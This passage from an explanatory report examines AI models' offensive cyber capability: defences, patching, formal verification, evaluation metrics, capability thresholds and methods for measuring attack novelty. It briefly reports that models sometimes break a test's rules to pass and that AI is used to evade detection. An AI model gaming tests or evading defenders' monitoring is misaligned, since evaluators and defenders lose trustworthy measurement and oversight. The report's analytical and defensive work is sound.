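Separating networks adds another barrier. For example, a company can keep its payroll system on machines that ordinary office computers cannot contact. An attacker who controls an office computer then has to find another way to reach the payroll system, however cleverly the attack began.

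These defences still depend on every path crossing the barrier, and an unforeseen route may go around it, for instance through a reused password. Both Astra models reached their goal on Zero Energy even though its designers had divided the network. Separation and least privilege reduce how much defenders have to foresee, but someone still has to check the barriers for gaps.

Defenders can look for an attack's effects without predicting its route. Whatever the route, a thief has to copy the data and a saboteur has to stop or damage something. Defenders can watch for unusually large transfers, or create a decoy account that no employee has any reason to use and raise an alarm when someone tries it.

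The NCSC found that the current frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, but warned that future ones may be quieter. Attackers are interested in avoiding detection, as 84.4% of the accounts in Anthropic's sample used AI in ways that the catalogue classes as evading defences.

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds before the attacker finishes. Neither AISI's ranges nor its cloud exercise tested whether staff would have stopped the intruder. Running the same model on Zero Energy with and without a security team on duty would measure how much the team helps. Outside the laboratory, responders may be in short supply. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some companies are refusing clients because they cannot keep up with the rise in attacks, although not all companies agree that the problem is so serious.

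### Patches and proofs

Fixing a flaw breaks every attack chain that depends on it, including chains nobody has thought of. The number of known flaws still open on a network depends on how fast fixes arrive and how long the company takes to install them:

open flaws ≈ fixes arriving per day × days taken to install each

If two fixes arrive each day and the company takes ten days to install each one, about 20 flaws are open at any time. An attacker could combine them into 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 chains of three. If the company takes two and a half days, only five flaws are open, which allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 chains. Installing fixes four times as fast therefore removes more than 99% of the possible chains. Most of the 6,840 would never have worked, but the company doesn't need to identify the ones that would have in order to remove them.

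AI makes patching harder by increasing the number of fixes. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. If fixes arrive three times as fast, a company must install them three times as fast to keep the number of open flaws the same. Patching also doesn't protect against a zero-day until someone who can fix it has found it.

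Machine-checked proofs can rule out some zero-days in advance. A computer checks each step of the reasoning, and the proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did this work with a partner, Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

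An attack chain that needs a memory-safety error in a program proven free of them will fail, even if no defender anticipated the rest of the chain. These proofs rule out the type of flaw that makes up most documented AI discoveries. But a proof covers only the property and conditions it states. If it assumes a maximum input size, it does not cover larger inputs, and proving that a library is free of memory errors does not stop an employee from giving away a password.

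### Chismon's argument

AI can help defenders with much of this work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes using AI to make systems more secure and improve threat detection. But Chismon (2026), in *One does not simply defend agentically*, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. Borrowing a phrase from the security researcher Halvar Flake, Chismon says that attackers' problems are mainly technical, while defenders' are largely political.

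Mistakes are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender acts on live systems that other people need. A bad patch can cut off employees' remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Suppose an attacker and a defender each have an AI agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. An attacker whose agent succeeds 1% of the time makes ten successful moves a day, while a defender whose agent is right 99% of the time still causes ten faults a day, some of which could be as disruptive as an attack.

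Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Under the NCSC's framework, the decision to automate an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts.

The argument is strongest for decisions during an attack, when a company might have minutes to decide whether to disconnect a server. It is much weaker for finding flaws in source code. If a model reports a flaw that isn't there, an engineer loses some time, but nothing stops working. Mozilla could therefore use Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox without taking the risks that Chismon describes, and fix the flaws in the next release.

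The NCSC itself hopes to automate more than this. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes its plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the agency envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person to intervene. Chismon accepts that AI could eventually do a great deal for defence, but thinks nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe. In the meantime, organisations have to keep improving their security by traditional means.

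### The response to Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, a week after reporting that real attackers were using nothing new, the NCSC responded to the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in the strongest models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and install patches within hours.

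Neither measure requires an organisation to predict a new attack route. The NCSC had helped review Zero Energy's design, so it knew that models had found routes the designers had failed to close. Its main advice was still to use defences that don't depend on predicting attacks. This counts against the fifth premise as a general rule, because an organisation can be well protected against an attack it did not foresee.

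But patching within hours is the kind of action Chismon warned about. An organisation with only hours can't test each patch thoroughly, and a patch that fails may do as much damage as an intruder. Some machines can't be restarted at short notice, which is why administrators left three known flaws unfixed on the network that MulVAL's developers analysed. An organisation that makes such an exception has to know which routes lead to the unpatched machine, because a route it doesn't foresee could still leave it exposed.

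## How capability and novelty are measured

Evaluators usually measure an AI agent's hacking ability by how often it succeeds, how far it gets, how much a success costs, or how long a task it can manage. Companies and governments use these figures to decide which precautions a model needs. These figures don't show whether anyone foresaw the attack, so measuring novelty requires other methods, most of which nobody has yet tried on AI attacks.

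### Solve rate, steps and cost

The solve rate is the share of tasks or attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. It doesn't measure partial progress, which is why AISI counted completed steps on The Last Ones. However, a step count measures progress only along a route the designers laid out.

Neither figure includes what the attempt cost. For an attacker, the useful figure is

cost per success = average cost of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

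The average cost of a successful attack has to include failed attempts. If a model costs $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in five, each success costs $250 on average, so a model that costs $150 per attempt and always succeeds is cheaper to attack with. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token, but an attacker also pays for failed runs, as Anthropic did in its search of OpenBSD.

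METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, offers a rule for choosing between these figures. The raw score is enough if spending more barely changes it, but if the score keeps rising, the measure has to take spending into account. Measures of hacking therefore need to include spending, because models got further on The Last Ones with each increase in budget that AISI tried.

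### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a stated reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. AISI usually sets the reliability at 80%. It assigns an expert time to each of its short tasks, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

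Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model's horizon is two hours at 50% reliability but only 30 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without its reliability level. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

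Time horizons compare very different tasks by how long they take people, and can be used to track progress over several years. The scale is rough because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that take people hours.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizons of the best models were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

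The February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks, which are related to hacking but broader, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over roughly the same period. This agreement is good evidence of rapid growth, although the two organisations tested many of the same models and used similar methods.

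By then the suite was nearly too easy to measure a horizon. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so it can't be calculated if the rate never drops that far. AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because, without it, the models succeeded too often to calculate a horizon. METR similarly observes that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful once models get very good.

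### What distorts the scores

Token limits make models look weaker than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifts the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the lower limit, so a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would shorten to about 2.9 months.

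A token limit lowers measured performance most on the longest tasks. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. An agent with a fixed limit can therefore make a full attempt at short tasks but runs out of tokens on long ones, and its failures there look like a lack of skill. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's short tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

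Weak agent software also makes a model seem less capable than it is. On the university network, ARTEMIS outscored Codex when both used the same model. A pass rate alone doesn't show whether better tools or instructions would have raised it, and AISI warns that bugs in a test can make an agent fail even when it has the necessary skill.

Contamination has the opposite effect and can inflate a model's score. A test is contaminated if the model has seen its solutions, usually because they were on the internet when the developer collected training data. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks (60%), including ten whose solutions it had seen. It solved only 14 of the other 30 (47%). OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench for this reason. Contamination is an even greater problem when measuring novelty. An agent that appears to invent an attack may be recalling one from an obscure conference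 talk, and a new test doesn't prevent this, because the model may have seen the technique without having seen the test.

Scores also overstate how well a model would do in a real attack when a range has no active defenders, as is the case with AISI's. Results on Irregular's short tasks give an idea of how much this could matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt in network attack and vulnerability research, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 52% of attempts at evading detection. A range where nobody responds to alarms doesn't test evasion, the model's weakest skill on these tasks.

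Small samples can overstate or understate a model's ability. If a model solves all six of a suite's longest tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 61%, since a model with that rate would solve all six about one time in twenty. Averages also hide some failures. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

A test can't distinguish between two models that both score 100%, even if they differ greatly on harder tasks, and it then understates how fast the better one is improving. Models also sometimes break a test's rules to solve it, so evaluators have to read the transcripts before counting a success, as AISI does for the results it publishes.

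### Novelty leaves no trace in the scores

Suppose two agents each attack the same range ten times and succeed six times, at $80 per attempt. One follows the planted route, and the other uses a route that no designer or red team had imagined. Both have a solve rate of 60% and a cost per success of $133. Their results would also count equally towards a time horizon, because task length is measured by the time an expert needs. Only their step counts would differ, and the second agent would score lower because it skipped the planted steps.

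GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy, which has no planted attack route. Even there, the success rate doesn't measure novelty, because it would have been the same if every designer had expected the route the model took.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stricter precautions. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by meeting either the "novel strategies" condition or the zero-day condition. It meets the zero-day condition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.

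On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, saying the model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description closely follows the zero-day condition. OpenAI accepted a mix of benchmark scores and expert-led assessments as evidence. Since either condition is enough, a developer whose model meets the zero-day condition does not need to measure novelty.

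If OpenAI had to apply the "novel strategies" condition, it would need more than benchmark scores. It would need a successful attack on a hardened target, a record proving that nobody had guided the model, and some standard for what people already knew. Zero Energy provided good evidence of the first two.

Before Astra, developers had difficulty showing that a model could not do such things. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue this. The developer identifies the ways a model could cause harm, chooses test tasks to stand in for each, and shows that the model fails them. The argument is convincing for a weak model, because even an original attack needs ordinary skills that a weak model lacks. It is much less convincing for a model that has them, because nobody can choose a task to stand in for an attack nobody has thought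 of.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are those at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional protections. In early 2025, a model would meet the cyber level if its assistance cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Google DeepMind (2025) later made its definitions more precise and described a wider assessment, which includes identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and explicitly determining whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

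A cost standard like the one from early 2025 requires different evidence than OpenAI's standard does. The developer would compare the money and time an attack takes with and without the model. A familiar attack would meet the standard if it became ten times cheaper, but a new attack that cost as much as the old ones would not, however brilliant it was.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the original policy tied each capability level to required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. A report can use any kind of evidence, including a test of novelty, and a reviewer can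 ask for such a test. The disadvantage is that people can disagree more easily about an argument than about whether a score passed a threshold.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends assessing these risks with detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A test built on such scenarios can check only for attacks that somebody has already described. But the scenarios also record what a company expected at a given date, so Forum members could keep them and compare them with the routes a model later took.

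### DeepMind's basket of attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to connect test scores to the economics of attacks. They argued that AI's main danger is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They proposed tracking a basket of typical attacks, the way economists price a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation.

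The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack, including phishing, ransomware and other malware, and zero-day attacks. They then used incident data and expert interviews to find each type's bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. Finally, they chose 50 unpublished challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages.

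An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model even in early 2025, solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Staying hidden (operational security) | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

These figures are weak evidence about models at the end of 2026, which are far better at exploitation. The pattern reverses Irregular's result for Astra, whose weakest skill was evasion, but the tests differ, so models' strengths may not have changed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that staying hidden was easier for their model because it required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They also found that the model often fell back on generic strategies or tried minor variations of a failed one, which is the opposite of what the claim about unanticipated attacks predicts.

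The framework is a good way to find out which familiar attacks are coming to require fewer resources. It would be slow to detect an unfamiliar one. The researchers planned to update the basket of attacks, but they could add a new type only after people had seen it or thought of it.

### SaferAI's estimates of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and estimated damage in money. The project came from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Its nine models each describe one type of attack, and in simplified form each calculates

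yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the success rate to 3%, the damage would triple to $60 million.

The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK. They first estimated the harm without AI, then asked experts how each factor would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine security experts did this for one of the attacks, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts to make estimates at larger scale. A simulation then drew thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the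 total harm.

The AI systems of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models. No single factor was responsible for the increase, and neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

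One of the two benchmarks was Cybench, and the best models have since solved almost all of it. The calculation can estimate the harm from a model that solves everything on the benchmark, but not how much more harm the next model could do. To estimate that, the experts would have to repeat the exercise with a harder benchmark.

Novelty could change the risk estimate only indirectly, for instance if an unforeseen route raised the chance of success. The risk models break attacks into steps from a catalogue of known techniques, so they would not show why the chance had risen. This may not matter to a company deciding how much to spend on security, since the damage is the same either way. It does matter for the claim that AI systems could discover attacks red teams would not anticipate, because a large estimate of harm could come from attacks that every red team would recognise.

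### Predictions, blind judges and catalogues

The most direct way to measure novelty is to have people write down the attack routes they expect before the model starts. The routes must be specific, because a red team that writes "the attacker steals a password" will rarely be wrong. Evaluators can also ask the team to assign probabilities to each route and to "something else", totalling 100%. A team that lists everything then has to spread its probabilities thinly. If the model takes a route to which the team gave 30%, the team anticipated it. If the model's routes repeatedly fall under "something else", and the team gave that only 5%, the model is finding attacks that the team did not foresee.

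Another approach is to have experts rate ideas without knowing who produced them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers to write research ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, though slightly less feasible. A security version could mix descriptions of attacks by AI agents and by red teams, edited into the same style so that the writing didn't reveal the source.

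Judges who know that an attack worked will tend to find it obvious. To avoid this, the organisers could mix working chains with plausible ones that fail, and ask expert judges to predict which would succeed. If the judges identified the red teams' working chains much more reliably than the AI agents', the agents would be exploiting connections that experts don't recognise even when they see them in writing. This would be stronger evidence than novelty ratings, because anyone can check the judges' predictions against whether the chains worked.

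Comparing attacks with a catalogue of known techniques takes the least work. Guru and colleagues compared activity from accounts banned by Anthropic with MITRE ATT&CK, but their method could not detect new combinations of techniques. Researchers could extend it by recording which technique followed which in past attacks. A pair that does not appear in that record might be new.

A pair of consecutive techniques that is missing from past records is only weak evidence that an attack is novel. The 482 techniques in one study form 231,842 ordered pairs. Records of 1,000 attacks with 15 steps each would contain 14,000 consecutive pairs, which could cover at most about 6% of the possibilities. Most of the other pairs would be useless, and some would be known to every tester but never have appeared in a report. Comparing attacks with past records is therefore best for narrowing hundreds of attacks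 down to a few worth showing to experts.

### How much both sides missed

When people and an AI system search the same software, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws neither of them found. The method, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches more and sees how many have marks. If few do, the lake probably contains many fish.

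Suppose people find 20 flaws in a program, an AI system finds 15, and 6 are the same. The AI system found 6 of the people's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, then its 15 are 30% of the total, and the total is 50:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together they found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain that both missed.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few shared flaws. One more shared flaw would lower the estimated total to 43, and one fewer would raise it to 60. A standard correction for small samples gives 47, with a plausible range from the 29 already found up to about 67.

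A bigger problem is the assumption that a flaw found by people is no easier for the AI system than any other flaw, when some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose the program really has 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard.

| | Exist | People find | AI finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 12 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Hard flaws | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

The last column gives averages for searchers who work independently within each group. The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 50, but the program has 100 flaws, and both sides missed 71 of them instead of 21. Both sides favored easy flaws, so their findings overlapped heavily, which makes it look as though little is left to find.

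Estimating the two groups separately would give the right totals here, 20 (12 × 9 / 5.4) and 80 (8 × 6 / 0.6). But researchers don't know in advance which flaws are hard, and they can't estimate much from a group in which both sides found only one of the same flaws, or none.

The formula errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the total number of flaws, if people and AI systems look for different things. If the two sides shared only 2 flaws, the formula would give a total of 150. But the overlap might be small because people had searched the login system while the AI system read the file-handling code. This case matters most to the claim that AI systems could find attacks people would not anticipate, yet the formula would give the same total for a program that was full of flaws. Researchers could compare the overlap between people and AI with the overlap between two groups of people.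 If the human groups often found the same flaws but rarely the ones the AI system found, the AI system would be searching differently.

Estimating the total number of flaws requires knowing how many both products found. If all 31 of the flaws that Doyensec confirmed from XBOW's product were among the 49 from Aikido's, the estimate would be 49, but if only 10 were, it would be 152.

Attack chains are harder to count than flaws because someone has to decide when two chains are the same. If a human's chain and an AI agent's chain share four steps out of five, a lenient judge would count them as the same chain and a strict judge would not. In the first example, a strict judge who cut the overlap from 6 to 3 would double the estimated total to 100.

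### The rediscovery studies of 2017

Two studies from 2017 measured how often separate people find the same flaw. Both cover years before language models could find flaws, so their results reflect people working without these models.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, which a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that after a year, outsiders would have found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. Using records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, they estimated that 15–20% are discovered independently at least twice within a year.

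The rates disagree largely because the studies counted different flaws. A group that makes exploits has good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, since an exploit loses most of its value when the software's maker fixes the flaw. Public records cover all reported flaws, including the easy ones. The mix of easy and hard flaws can change the rate a lot. In the invented example above, the AI system found 45% of the easy flaws that people had found, but only 7.5% of the hard ones.

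The studies also counted different events. The study of the private collection could count a rediscovery only if somebody made the flaw public. It would miss a spy agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret, so 5.7% is a minimum. The software makers' records include duplicate reports that arrived before the flaw became public. Rewards for reporting flaws also draw many people to the same popular programs, often with the same tools, which makes duplicates more common. But people stop reporting a flaw once its maker has fixed it, so these records miss rediscoveries that would have happened later.

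Even at the higher rate, at least 80% of flaws are not reported by anyone else within a year. If an AI system finds a flaw that nobody else finds for a year, the flaw would meet the definition of one that others did not foresee in that year. It would not be evidence that AI finds things people can't, because the same usually happens when a person finds a flaw.

Researchers could learn more by comparing AI-found flaws with human-found flaws in the same programs, counting how often other people, working without AI, reported each kind before it was fixed. If people rediscovered 15% of the human-found flaws but only 7.5% of the AI-found ones, the AI systems would be finding flaws that people are less likely to find. Researchers would need about 275 flaws of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Anthropic had a suitable collection of AI-found flaws in April 2026,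 when nearly all of Claude Mythos Preview's findings were still unfixed. The main difficulty now would be finding enough researchers who still search without AI.
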